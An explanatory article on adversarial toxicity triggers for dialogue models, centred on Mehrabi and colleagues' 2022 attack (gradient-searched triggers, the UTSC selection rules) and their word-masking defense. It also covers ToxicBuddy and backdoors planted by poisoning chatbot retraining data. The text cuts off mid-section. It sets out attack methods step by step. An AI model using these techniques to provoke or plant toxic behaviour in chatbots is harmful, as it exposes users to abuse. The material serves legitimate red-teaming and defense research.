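# Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers in Chatbots and a Defense That Finds and Masks the Words Responsible

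## Why chatbots gave toxic replies, and the two earlier ways of provoking them

A toxicity trigger is a word or phrase that makes a chatbot more likely to answer with abuse. The chatbots of the late 2010s learned abusive language because developers trained them on very large collections of public conversation, which contain insults and slurs. Some users then looked for messages that would provoke it. Microsoft put a chatbot named Tay on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew it in less than a day because of its racist and sexist tweets.

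*Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers* (Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues, 2022) presented an automatic method for writing messages that provoke toxic replies but pass for ordinary conversation. It also presented a defense that traces a toxic reply to particular words in the message and masks them. Ninareh Mehrabi, Fred Morstatter and Aram Galstyan worked at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, and Mehrabi held a fellowship from the USC + Amazon Center on Secure and Trusted Machine Learning. Ahmad Beirami did the work at Meta AI and had moved to Google Research by the time the paper appeared in July.

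In the experiments, an adversary sends messages meant to provoke a toxic reply from a chatbot, called the defender. In most of them, the adversary is also a chatbot. The models date from 2019 and 2020 and are much smaller than current assistants, so the results describe only that generation.

### A chatbot made from Reddit

The chatbot in those experiments was the small version of DialoGPT, a dialogue model from Microsoft, which means a language model trained to produce the next turn of a conversation. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *DialoGPT*, used the design of GPT-2, OpenAI's general text generator, and trained their models on Reddit reply chains from 2005 to 2017, which contained about 147 million exchanges, or 1.8 billion words. They made three sizes, with 117, 345 and 762 million parameters.

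DialoGPT handles text as tokens, which are common words or fragments of words, from a vocabulary of 50,257. Write the conversation so far, S, as the tokens x₁ to x_m, and the reply, T, as the tokens from x_{m+1} to x_N. The model's probability for the reply is then a product, with one factor for each token:

$$p(T \mid S) = \prod_{n=m+1}^{N} p(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1})$$

A chatbot generates each new token based on all the preceding text, including the other party's latest message. An adversary in a chat cannot alter the model, but it can word its messages to make toxic tokens more probable.

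Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft knew about the risk. They dropped replies that matched a large blocklist of offensive phrases and left out many subreddits with a bad reputation. They warned that the model could still give offense and might agree with unethical or offensive statements. They held back their code for generating replies because of occasional toxic output.

Later measurements support the warning. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) had DialoGPT reply to Reddit threads. A toxicity classifier flagged about a fifth of its replies, not much more than the 16.5% it flagged among replies written by people. DialoGPT did far worse in conversations where somebody was trying to provoke a chatbot, with human judges rating only 52.8% of its replies as acceptable. Its tendency to agree partly explains this. For example, when a user said he went to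 the park to take people's things while they weren't looking, DialoGPT replied that it sounded like fun.

### Scoring toxicity and fluency

Large automatic experiments produce too many replies for people to read, so researchers rely on toxicity classifiers, models that score how likely a text is to be toxic. A text counts as toxic if its score passes a set threshold. Mehrabi and colleagues used three such classifiers.

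Laura Hanu built Toxic-bert at Unitary, a company that works on detecting harmful content online. It is a version of BERT, a Google language model, trained on comments from a public competition set by Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. Perspective API is Jigsaw's online scoring service. Its *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Xu and colleagues at Facebook AI Research trained the third, the Safety classifier, on about 150,000 Wikipedia comments, 8,000 offensive messages collected with dialogue in mind, and 16,000 examples that crowdworkers wrote to fool earlier classifiers.

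Mehrabi and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5 for Perspective API and kept the developers' defaults, which they did not state, for Toxic-bert and the Safety classifier. They found Toxic-bert the least sensitive and the Safety classifier the most, with Perspective API in between and closest to human judgment. The same reply can therefore count as toxic under the Safety classifier but not under Toxic-bert, so a percentage of toxic replies is hard to interpret without knowing which classifier produced it.

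Perspective API also makes the experiments hard to repeat. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service. They point out that Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers or a log of changes. When other researchers rescored a standard set of test prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service closes after December 31, 2026, so there will be no way to check the Perspective figures from 2022. Hartmann and colleagues also object that the service scores each text in isolation. DialoGPT's cheerful answer to the thief contains no rude word, so a classifier that scores only the answer is unlikely to flag it.

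Fluency needs a measure too, and the usual one is perplexity, which expresses how improbable a text is under a language model. For a text of N tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(x_n \mid x_1,\dots,x_{n-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 39 means that the model was on average about as uncertain as if it were picking each token from 39 equally likely ones. Mehrabi and colleagues measured roughly the same perplexity with GPT-2 for ordinary DialoGPT conversations. A text with low perplexity is predictable but not necessarily sensible, since a fluent remark can still have nothing to do with the conversation.

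### Searching for a trigger by gradient

Wallace, Feng and colleagues showed in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) that a program can find triggers without a person writing them. A universal adversarial trigger (UAT) is a short sequence of tokens that pushes a model toward a chosen kind of output regardless of the text that follows. The search requires access to the model's internals, but once a trigger is found, anyone can use it by pasting it in front of a message.

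Formally, the search looks for the trigger t_adv that minimizes the expected loss over inputs t from some collection 𝒯:

$$\arg\min_{t_{adv}} \; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{T}}\left[\mathcal{L}(\tilde{y}, f(t_{adv}; t))\right]$$

Here f is the model, ỹ is the output the adversary wants, and the loss 𝓛 is small when the model leans toward ỹ. With a text generator there is no single output to aim at, because a good generator will continue whatever the user wrote. Wallace and colleagues therefore aimed at a set 𝒴 of texts with similar content, in this case racist statements, and used the loss

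$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mathcal{Y},\,t\sim\mathcal{T}}\sum_{i=1}^{|y|}\log\left(1-p(y_i \mid t_{adv}, t, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})\right)$$

Each term falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the next target token, so a low total means the trigger has made the set of statements as a whole more likely. Thirty hand-written statements were enough for 𝒴. Leaving the user's text t out of the calculation simplified the search and gave similar results.

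Mehrabi and colleagues write the same goal as a quantity to maximize, with t now standing for the trigger and θ for the trained model:

$$f_{\mathrm{UAT}} = \sum_{y\in\mathcal{Y}}\sum_{i=1}^{|y|}\log P(y_i \mid y_{1:i-1}; t, \theta)$$

Both formulas favor making the target tokens more probable, but they weigh the tokens differently. A single target token with a probability near zero adds a large penalty under the second formula but almost no extra penalty under the first.

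The search starts from a placeholder of the desired length, such as the word "the" repeated several times. For GPT-2, Wallace and colleagues used six copies of "a". Longer triggers work better but are easier to notice, so the length is a compromise. The program runs the model on the placeholder, either alone or in front of each input in a batch, and computes the loss.

Next it has to decide which token to swap for which. An attack on an image can brighten a pixel slightly and see whether that helps, but there is no word slightly to one side of "the". What the program can do is compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. The gradient gives a straight-line estimate of the effect of any swap. By this estimate, the best replacement for the token at position i is the one whose embedding e′ᵢ, out of the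 vocabulary 𝒱, gives the lowest value of

$$\arg\min_{e'_i\in\mathcal{V}}\;\left[e'_i - e_{adv_i}\right]^{\top}\nabla_{e_{adv_i}}\mathcal{L}$$

The program can score the entire vocabulary this way with less computation than running the model once. The estimate is rough because two tokens can lie far apart and the loss may not follow a straight line between them. So the program uses it only to shortlist candidates (100 for each position in the GPT-2 search), then tries each one in the trigger and computes the true loss. It works through the positions from left to right, keeping the best versions of the trigger at each step, a method known as beam search. Wallace and colleagues had limited computing power, so they kept only one version for GPT-2. After the last position, the program recomputes the gradients and starts again from the first, stopping when no swap improves the result.

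The search on the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 produced a six-token string. Wallace and colleagues generated 100 texts from the string alone and labelled them by hand. They judged 98% to be racial or offensive in content, and 63% contained an explicitly racist statement. (The finer breakdown in their appendix adds up to 110%, so it is omitted here.) One token in the string names a group of people, but GPT-2 produced explicit racism in only 2% of 100 samples when given that word alone, so the word does not by itself account for the string's effect. The string also worked on the 345-million-parameter model, which was not used in the search, and 58% of that model's samples were explicitly racist.

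The method has an obvious weakness as an attack on a chatbot: its loss function doesn't favor triggers that read as English, so it produces runs of word fragments and stray capitals. When Mehrabi and colleagues ran the search against DialoGPT, the attack phrases had an average perplexity of about 10⁷ under GPT-2, against 39 for normal chat. A model that gave every token in GPT-2's vocabulary the same probability would score 50,257, so GPT-2 predicted these phrases worse than random guessing would. An operator can easily catch such triggers by rejecting messages above a perplexity cut-off between 39 and 10⁷. Voice assistants are safer still, because speech recognition turns sound into plausible words and can't pass on a string of fragments. Wallace and colleagues recognized the weakness and listed grammatical triggers as future work.

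### Paying people to provoke the bot

People write natural messages without special effort, so Xu and colleagues hired crowdworkers to chat with a bot over 14 turns and goad it into saying something unsafe. After each reply, the worker marked it as safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, guessed how much of the population would object. Three other workers later checked the labels. The Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset contains 5,784 dialogues and 78,874 utterances. About 40% of the utterances are offensive, and a third of those came from the bots. Workers got at least one offensive reply in nearly four out of five dialogues.

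Bots replied offensively to about a third of offensive messages, but to only 12.9% of safe ones. The automatic attack of 2022 relies on this finding. Experienced workers could also provoke offensive replies with clean messages. When Xu and colleagues told the workers to ask open questions about sensitive subjects and limit profanity, the bots' replies became more offensive even though the workers' messages became less so.

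The same team proposed a two-stage filter that pairs a dialogue model with a toxicity classifier. The classifier checks both the user's message and the model's draft reply. If it flags either one, the system discards the reply and sends a stock sentence instead. One version is a noncommittal apology. The other is a non sequitur that asks whether the user would like to talk about something else and suggests a random topic from a list of 1,087 considered safe. In one test dialogue, the system responded to a user who had called old people gross by offering to discuss the singer Gary Numan. The stock sentence becomes part of the conversation history as the chat continues.

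Facebook's chatbot BlenderBot gave acceptable replies to 55% of the provoking test dialogues without the filter and 87.2% with it. The share rose to 94.4% when the filter's classifier was also trained on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data. Xu and colleagues had human judges rate the replies because a system that filters its output with a classifier will look perfect if the same classifier grades it.

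Whether the change of subject spoils the conversation depends on how often it happens. Raters found the filtered BlenderBot about as engaging as the unfiltered one, but they were judging friendly chats, in which the two filters just mentioned produced a non sequitur 2.6% and 0.3% of the time. A user who keeps straying near a sensitive subject would get non sequiturs far more often. Mehrabi and colleagues object to the method for this reason, and their masking defense is meant to keep the conversation on the subject.

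They object that the human attacks are expensive. Workers in the Facebook study became more successful as a conversation went on, which Xu and colleagues attributed to the workers learning that particular bot's weak points. A developer with a new model would have to pay for that learning again. Any perplexity check will stop what the gradient search finds, though the search needs no crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' messages would pass the check, but every conversation takes somebody's time.

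## How the attack writes a fluent message that draws a toxic reply

Mehrabi and colleagues wanted attack messages that could be written without crowdworkers and still pass a perplexity check. They call an attack imperceptible if its message is fluent, relevant to the earlier turns and coherent with the conversation. The definition doesn't require the message itself to be non-toxic, so a grammatical, on-topic insult counts as imperceptible.

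### Adding a fluency term to the search

The obvious repair for nonsensical triggers is to reward the gradient search for finding probable ones. UAT-LM does this by adding a second term to the UAT objective:

$$f_{\text{UAT-LM}}(t) = f_{\text{UAT}}(t) + |\mathcal{Y}| \cdot \sum_{j=1}^{k} \log P(t_j \mid t_1, \dots, t_{j-1}; \theta)$$

The first term is high when the trigger t makes the toxic target texts in 𝒴 likely. The second term, the fluency score, is high when the model assigns high probability to each of the trigger's k tokens, given the tokens before it. The factor |𝒴| is the number of target texts, and it keeps the fluency score from losing weight as the first term sums over more targets.

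This formula doesn't include the conversation, so a six-token trigger, the length used in the experiments, could be perfect English and still be unrelated to what was being discussed. The formula doesn't guarantee fluency either, because the search can accept an improbable token that raises the first term enough. The average perplexity of the attack phrases fell from about 10⁷ to about 10⁴, which is still only about five times better than random guessing. The extra term also led the search to more toxic triggers, which Mehrabi and colleagues credit for making UAT-LM more effective than plain UAT.

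### One trigger word and ten candidate messages

Their other method, Unigram Trigger with Selection Criteria (UTSC), has the dialogue model write the message. The adversary runs the gradient search for single-word triggers, starting from a different word each time, such as "the" or "a". It then gives the dialogue model the conversation so far and one of these trigger words, and the model generates a candidate message. Ten trigger words yield ten candidates. The candidates should be relevant because the model uses the conversation history to generate them, and a single trigger word does little damage to their fluency.

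The adversary scores each candidate i with the three toxicity classifiers and averages the results into a toxicity score xᵢ. It sends one candidate, chosen by one of three rules:

- UTSC-1 sends the most toxic candidate, $\arg\max_i x_i$.
- UTSC-2 sends the least toxic candidate that still counts as toxic, $\arg\min_i \{x_i \mid x_i \ge T\}$, where T is the threshold. If no candidate reaches T, it sends the most toxic one.
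- UTSC-3 sends the least toxic candidate, $\arg\min_i x_i$.

As an invented example, suppose that T is 0.5 and the candidates score 0.04, 0.09, 0.15, 0.22, 0.31, 0.38, 0.47, 0.56, 0.71 and 0.88. UTSC-1 sends the message scoring 0.88, UTSC-2 the one scoring 0.56 and UTSC-3 the one scoring 0.04. If the top three candidates were removed, none of the rest would reach the threshold, and UTSC-1 and UTSC-2 would both send the message scoring 0.47.

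Mehrabi and colleagues also tried selecting messages by length, which made no clear difference. They mention perplexity as another possible criterion but did not use it, so the selection step does not favor fluent messages.

Natural-sounding triggers had been tried before. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) looked for phrases that make a classifier mislabel any text they precede. They used a generator that turns a list of random numbers into a phrase, and adjusted the numbers by gradient until the phrase misled the classifier. Limiting how far the numbers could move kept the phrases close to English. One eight-word trigger cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on negative film reviews from 82.57% to 8.55%. A nonsensical trigger from the older search cut it to 2.85%, so making the trigger sound natural weakened the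 attack somewhat.

Song and colleagues also describe parallel work by Pepa Atanasova, Dustin Wright and Isabelle Augenstein that is closer to UTSC. Those researchers attacked fact-checking models by finding one-word triggers and having a language model write text from them. UTSC also uses the conversation history and selects its message by toxicity score.

### What happened in 100 conversations

The small DialoGPT model generated both sides of 100 conversations of ten turns each. Half opened with a sentence from Wizard of Wikipedia, a dataset of mostly neutral topics, and half with one from a Reddit collection with more sensitive topics. The adversary attacked on the third turn, when there was some earlier dialogue for the message to fit. Attack effectiveness is the percentage of conversations in which the defender's reply to the attack was toxic.

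This setup favors the adversary, because the trigger search needs a model's gradients and the adversary had a copy of the defender's model. If the chatbot's weights were private, the adversary would have to search on another model, and the triggers it found might not work on the chatbot. Mehrabi and colleagues tested whether the attack transfers between toxicity classifiers, but not between dialogue models.

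UTSC-1 and UAT-LM were the most effective attacks when measured with Toxic-bert and Perspective API, while plain UAT was most effective when measured with the Safety classifier. UTSC-2 was weaker and UTSC-3 weakest, which fits the earlier finding with human attackers that toxic messages draw more toxic replies. The attacks worked at least as well after neutral openings as after sensitive ones.

People judged about 20% of the replies toxic, close to the figure from Perspective API. With 100 conversations and a single run, that rate has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so small differences between attacks could be due to chance.

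The 20% rate also needs to be compared with the rate in ordinary conversation. Mehrabi and colleagues chart a bar for conversations without an attack but give no number for it, and other experiments offer only rough substitutes. Xu and colleagues' classifier flagged about a fifth of DialoGPT's replies to ordinary Reddit threads. But when Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022), in *Why So Toxic?*, sent messages from a dataset that bars offensive language to the medium-sized DialoGPT, Perspective API found none of the replies toxic. The share of the 20% that the attack caused therefore depends heavily on the classifier and the kind of conversation.

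Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk rated 100 conversations for each of UAT, UAT-LM and UTSC-1. Three workers rated each conversation, for a total of 900 annotations. They scored the attack's fluency and relevance and the conversation's coherence from 1 (poor) to 3 (good), and marked the reply as toxic or not. The table gives the average perplexity of the attack messages and the workers' agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree.

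| | UAT | UAT-LM | UTSC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity under GPT-2 | about 10⁷ | about 10⁴ | about 160 |
| Agreement on coherence | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Agreement on fluency | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Agreement on relevance | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Agreement on toxicity | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.53 |

These values are middling. If a fifth of replies are toxic, two people labelling at random in that proportion would agree 68% of the time, and a kappa of 0.53 means the real labellers agreed about 85% of the time.

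UTSC-1 had the best average ratings for coherence, fluency and relevance, and most of its fluency scores were moderate or good. Its perplexity is still about four times that of unaltered DialoGPT conversations (160 versus 39). Whether a perplexity check could use that gap to detect the attack depends on how much perplexity varies among ordinary messages, which cannot be determined from the averages.

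The workers did not rate any conversations without an attack, so the ratings show that UTSC-1 reads better than two attacks with very high perplexity, but not that it reads like normal chat. Song and colleagues did include untouched texts when they asked people whether a text was natural. Raters judged 44% of the texts with the new triggers natural, compared with 23% of those with the older triggers and 83% of the untouched texts. There may be a similar gap between UTSC-1 and normal chat.

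The attack might also have merely exploited quirks of the classifiers, since the same three both selected the messages and graded the replies. Mehrabi and colleagues checked this by having the adversary select messages with Toxic-bert alone. The other two classifiers still labeled replies toxic at comparable rates, and the average Perspective score of the replies fell only slightly, from 0.21 with all three classifiers to 0.19. The human ratings are stronger evidence because Toxic-bert and Perspective API tend to agree. Si and colleagues found that they agreed on 96% of a sample of chatbot messages and replies.

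### Fluent messages that are openly toxic

An appendix to the 2022 paper gives Perspective scores for the adversary's messages as well as the replies, and these show what kind of message does the provoking:

| Rule | Message, mean | Message, highest | Reply, mean | Reply, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTSC-1 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.93 |
| UTSC-2 | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| UTSC-3 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.64 |

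The average UTSC-1 message scores well above the threshold of 0.5, and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so most of the messages probably exceed the threshold. The strongest attack is imperceptible only in the paper's sense, because a person would notice many of these messages and a toxicity classifier would flag them.

So a filter on incoming messages could probably stop much of UTSC-1, although the experiments did not include one. The two-stage system of Xu and colleagues already checks both the user's message and the draft reply. An adversary who expected a filter would have to switch to UTSC-3, whose replies were on average hardly more toxic than its messages.

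When the adversary used only Perspective API to select messages, no UTSC-3 message scored above 0.14 for toxicity, but at least one reply reached 0.64. Clean messages can therefore draw toxic replies from DialoGPT, though Mehrabi and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

The UTSC-2 scores should carry less weight because they don't fit the rule as described. When the adversary selects with Perspective API alone and T is 0.5, the UTSC-2 message can never score further from 0.5 than the UTSC-1 message chosen from the same candidates. But the published means and variances imply an average squared distance from 0.5 of 0.06 for UTSC-2 and about 0.03 for UTSC-1. Perhaps the program handled conversations without a toxic candidate differently from the written rule.

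A recent attack on a sentiment classifier made a similar tradeoff for natural wording. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) kept the 2019 gradient search but allowed only common sequences of parts of speech, such as adverb, adjective and noun, and penalized high perplexity under GPT-2. Its triggers cut accuracy on positive film reviews from 0.91 to 0.04 and on negative ones from 0.89 to 0.12. One trigger was "irredeemably disgusting garbage". A review that opens with those words has arguably become negative, so labeling it negative is not clearly a mistake. Song and colleagues avoided this problem by barring sentiment words from their triggers. Retraining on the generated triggers raised the accuracy of Arockiaraj and colleagues' model under attack from 0.12 to 0.48.

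### Provoking a chatbot with clean messages

Mehrabi and colleagues point out that ordinary users could set off toxic replies by accident, since the triggers look like normal conversation. This is more plausible for mild messages than for the insults that UTSC-1 tends to select.

Si and colleagues measured how often mild messages draw toxic replies. They fed posts from 4chan's Politically Incorrect board and four Reddit forums to two chatbots, and counted a text as toxic if Perspective API scored it 0.5 or more. Their figures imply that about 7% of the non-toxic 4chan posts drew a toxic reply from a small version of BlenderBot, compared with 11% of the toxic ones. For non-toxic Reddit posts, the rate was between 0.5% and 1.7%, depending on the forum and the chatbot. Toxic replies to non-toxic messages are therefore uncommon, but a chatbot with many users would produce them regularly. Posts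 that asked questions or discussed race, gender or politics were especially likely to draw them.

The same researchers used these accidental cases to build an attack called ToxicBuddy. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on the non-toxic 4chan posts that had drawn toxic replies, so that it would write similar ones. This requires many queries to some chatbot at the start, but no access to the target's internals and no further queries to the target while preparing the attack.

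Of 3,000 generated queries sent to the medium-sized DialoGPT, 8.27% were non-toxic and drew a toxic reply. The rate rose to 10.7% when each query had to begin with one of 30 three-word openings common among the successful posts, such as "why does he". There was no such increase under a separate dialogue safety classifier, which flagged 3.70% of the replies to the basic version and 3.27% of the replies to the version with required openings.

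"Non-toxic" here means only that the query scored below 0.5. For example, one query asked why Americans were so blind, which is a loaded question even though it contains no abusive word. DialoGPT answered that it was because they were stupid.

Si and colleagues also adapted UAT-LM to their setting, where it scored only 2.00% against DialoGPT. That comparison favors ToxicBuddy, because the measure does not count toxic replies to toxic queries, and UAT-LM tends to produce toxic triggers. They did not test UTSC, which solves a different problem from ToxicBuddy. UTSC-1 fits its message to a conversation but often uses abusive language. ToxicBuddy mostly avoids language that a classifier would flag, but its queries did not have to be relevant to anything, because Si and colleagues sent them as single messages without any earlier conversation.

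A filter on incoming messages would miss most of ToxicBuddy's queries, so Si and colleagues tried three other defenses:

- A safety filter that replaces unsafe utterances cut the improved attack's success against DialoGPT from 10.7% to 3.83%, and against the large BlenderBot from 9.90% to 1.23%.
- Using a smaller BlenderBot trained to imitate the large one cut the basic attack's success from 6.67% to 3.27%, with almost no change in perplexity on ordinary messages.
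- Fine-tuning the large BlenderBot on 10,000 conversations about recovering gracefully from an offensive remark cut the basic attack's success from 6.67% to 2.77%.

The safety filter worked best, but they judged that it would make the chatbot significantly less useful, because users who had sent inoffensive messages would get no proper answer. They did not measure this effect. As with the filter of Xu and colleagues, it probably affects mainly users who discuss sensitive subjects.

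### Triggers planted during training

All of these attacks leave the model unchanged and search for words that already trigger toxic replies. An attacker who can influence the training data can instead train a chatbot to respond to a trigger of the attacker's choice. In *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023) studied this for chatbots whose developers regularly retrain them on recent conversations with users. Automated accounts posing as users sent the chatbot toxic messages, which were then included in the next round of training. One version of the attack made the chatbot more toxic in general. The other, a backdoor, made it give toxic replies when a particular phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise.

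Backdoors proved harder to plant in chatbots than in classifiers, but poisoning takes little data. Citing the earlier study, Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimus* that toxic samples need to make up about 1% of the training set.

The two kinds of attack also differ in whom they harm. A poisoned chatbot can insult people who did nothing to provoke it. Weeks and colleagues object that it is unclear how queries like ToxicBuddy's hurt ordinary users. In a private chat with an unpoisoned chatbot, only the person who provoked the toxic reply sees it. Ordinary users are at risk mainly when they trigger such a reply by accident or read one that someone else provoked in a group chat.

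## How the defense traces a toxic reply to words in the message and masks them

Unlike the non sequitur defense, the defense by Mehrabi and colleagues is meant to keep the conversation on topic. They assume that a few words in the adversary's message are responsible for the toxic reply. If the chatbot answers the same message with those words masked, its reply should be harmless and still fit the conversation.

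The defender handles each reply as follows:

1. It generates a reply and scores it with Toxic-bert. If the reply doesn't count as toxic, the defender sends it.
2. If the reply is toxic, the defender looks for the token in it that contributed most to the toxic label. This is the L1 token.
3. It then looks for the token in the adversary's message that contributed most to the L1 token. This is the L2 token.
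4. It masks the L2 token and generates a new reply.
5. It scores the new reply with Toxic-bert and sends it if it passes. Otherwise it repeats the search and masks more of the message.

The defense checks the chatbot's reply for toxicity, not the incoming message, so an insult that draws a polite answer does not activate it. It masks words only in the adversary's latest message. If an earlier turn caused the toxic reply, masking may not help, and the published procedure does not provide a stock sentence to use instead.

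### Finding the toxic word in the reply

Mehrabi and colleagues found the L1 token with *Transformers Interpret*, an open-source library that scores how much each word contributed to a model's output. The library mainly uses Integrated Gradients and a close variant, Layer Integrated Gradients.

Integrated Gradients compares the real text with a blank baseline, for example one in which every embedding is zero. It moves from the baseline to the real text in small steps, and at each step it measures how sensitive the classifier's output is to each part of the input. The score for input component i is

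$$A_i = (x_i - x_{0,i})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x_0+\alpha(x-x_0))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here f is the classifier's output, x is the real input, x₀ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. A token's score is the sum of the scores of its embedding's components. If f is smooth, all the token scores add up to the classifier's output on the real input minus its output on the baseline.

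The library's documentation demonstrates this with a sentiment classifier and the sentence "I love you, I like you". "Love" scores 0.78 and "like" scores 0.19, where a positive score means the word pushed the classifier toward the label it chose. In a toxic reply, the L1 token is the word with the highest score for the toxic label.

### Tracing that word back to the message

The second search is harder because a word in a reply often has no counterpart in the message. For example, "thanks" may be a response to the polite "would like" in the question before it. Tuan, Pryor and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanation of Dialogue Response Generation*, introduced a method called LERG to find such links. It removes parts of the message and measures how the log-probability of each token in the reply changes. One version of it uses the formula

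$$\Phi_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}\subseteq x\setminus\{x_i\}}\left[\log P_\theta(y_j \mid \tilde{x}\cup\{x_i\},\, y_{<j}) - \log P_\theta(y_j \mid \tilde{x},\, y_{<j})\right]$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the message, and xᵢ is its i-th token.
- yⱼ is the j-th token of the reply, and y with the subscript <j stands for the reply tokens before it.
- x̃ is a version of the message without xᵢ and possibly without other tokens.
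- P with the subscript θ is the probability that the dialogue model assigns.
- 𝔼 is the average over many versions x̃.

Φᵢⱼ is therefore high when putting xᵢ back into the message usually makes yⱼ much more likely. The defense sets j to the position of the L1 token and picks the message token with the highest Φᵢⱼ as the L2 token.

The defense has to average over many versions of a message because removing one word may change little if another word still triggers the toxic reply. If a message contains two insults, for example, the effect of the first shows only in versions without the second. This idea comes from the Shapley value in game theory, which divides a team's winnings by averaging what each player adds to smaller teams.

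The usual Shapley calculation compares probabilities, while LERG compares their logarithms. Suppose removing a word cuts one reply token's probability from 0.8 to 0.4 and another's from 0.02 to 0.01. The first drop is 40 times as large, but LERG gives both tokens the same score because both probabilities halved. Comparing the probabilities directly would tend to make tokens that were very likely to begin with look the most affected.

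A message of 20 tokens has more than a million possible altered versions, so LERG uses a random sample. Tuan and colleagues used 1,000 altered inputs and changed at most half of each to keep them similar to real messages. Running the model this many times would slow a live chatbot, but only when Toxic-bert flags a reply.

The other version of LERG fits a simple linear model to the altered messages, in which each word adds a fixed amount to the predicted effect. Mehrabi and colleagues do not say which version they used. The Shapley-style version did better when Tuan and colleagues tested LERG on two models, one of them DialoGPT, that they had fine-tuned on a dataset of everyday conversations. One test removed the top-ranked words, which should make the real reply harder for the model to predict. On this test, the Shapley-style version beat by 12.8% a similar calculation that used plain probabilities.

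Tuan and colleagues also showed people only the top fifth of the words in a message and asked them to pick the real reply from four options. People picked correctly 56% of the time with the words chosen by the Shapley-style version, and 36% of the time with randomly chosen words.

In all these tests, the replies being explained were written by people. Tuan and colleagues chose human replies because a model's own replies contain errors that build up from word to word. The defense applies LERG to replies the chatbot generates, so the tests support this use only indirectly.

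### One invented exchange

Suppose an adversary writes "Fools like football" and the chatbot drafts the reply "You are an idiot". The exchange and the numbers here are invented, and each word counts as one token.

Toxic-bert scores the draft at 0.93, so the defender does not send it. Integrated Gradients gives "idiot" a score of 0.90 and every other word 0.10 or less, which makes "idiot" the L1 token. LERG then computes the probability of "idiot" after "You are an" for different versions of the message:

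| Other words kept | Probability without "fools" | Probability with "fools" | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.02 | 0.16 | 2.08 |
| like | 0.02 | 0.16 | 2.08 |
| football | 0.03 | 0.12 | 1.39 |
| like, football | 0.03 | 0.24 | 2.08 |

The average change is 1.91, which is the score for "fools". The same table gives 0.17 for "like" and 0.23 for "football", so "fools" is the L2 token. The three scores add up to 2.31, close to the 2.48 by which the whole message raises the log-probability of "idiot". LERG is designed to make the sum of the scores close to this total.

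The defender masks "fools" and generates a new reply, "I love it, who is your team?" Toxic-bert scores this at 0.02 and the defender sends it. The reply is friendly and about football, but it ignores what the adversary said about people who like football. Masking can keep the topic but lose the point of the message, which would matter more if a user were complaining that somebody had called them a fool.

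### What 100% effectiveness means

Mehrabi and colleagues tested the defense on the same 100 conversations they had used for the attacks. With the defense in place, Toxic-bert detected no toxic replies under any of the five attacks. Masking one token was always enough, except under UAT-LM, where it was enough in almost 90% of cases and the rest took up to three.

The classifier that decides when the loop stops also grades the replies behind the 100% figure, a weakness Xu and colleagues avoided by using human judges. A loop that masked words at random would also score 100% if it finished, so the figure shows that the loop ended, not that the replies were harmless. A reply that Toxic-bert misses, such as DialoGPT's cheerful answer to the thief, would probably never enter the loop. The other two classifiers found smaller reductions.

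The number of masked tokens is more informative, since nothing in the design guarantees that one will do. To see whether the choice of token matters, Mehrabi and colleagues compared their defense with trigger masking, which hides the words that the gradient search had found. A real defender would not know these words. Even with this advantage, trigger masking did worse:

| Attack | Masked words | Fall in toxic replies |
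|---|---|---|
| UTSC-1 | the trigger word | 75% |
| UTSC-2 | the trigger word | 50% |
| UTSC-3 | the trigger word | 0% |
| UAT | one trigger token | 71% |
| UAT | all six trigger tokens | 71% |
| UAT-LM | one trigger token | 55% |
| UAT-LM | all six trigger tokens | 77% |

Mehrabi and colleagues attribute this to the other words in the message. In a UTSC attack, the dialogue model continues from the trigger word, and the words it adds may be more toxic than the trigger and do more to provoke the reply. The gradient search also looks for words that make toxic text likely in general, while LERG looks for the word that provoked one particular reply.

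They did not test the two simplest alternatives, masking a random word or generating a second reply to the unaltered message. If the chatbot picks its words partly at random, a second reply will sometimes be clean by chance. Trigger masking also generates a new reply but still left a quarter of the toxic replies to UTSC-1, which suggests that chance does not fully explain the defense's success.

All of these percentages rest on few cases. If a fifth of the 100 conversations turned toxic, the defense succeeded 20 times out of 20, which is statistically consistent with a true success rate as low as 83%. There may have been even fewer, because Toxic-bert flags less than the other classifiers. The three UAT-LM figures (77%, 55% and "almost 90%") are close to seven, five and eight out of nine, but they also roughly fit a total of 22 cases. The 0% for UTSC-3, the weakest attack, could come from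 a single conversation.

### How people rated the new replies

Workers on Mechanical Turk rated 27 conversations for each of the three defenses: the new one, the non sequitur and trigger masking. Three workers rated each conversation, giving 243 annotations. The workers used the same rating scales as in the attack study.

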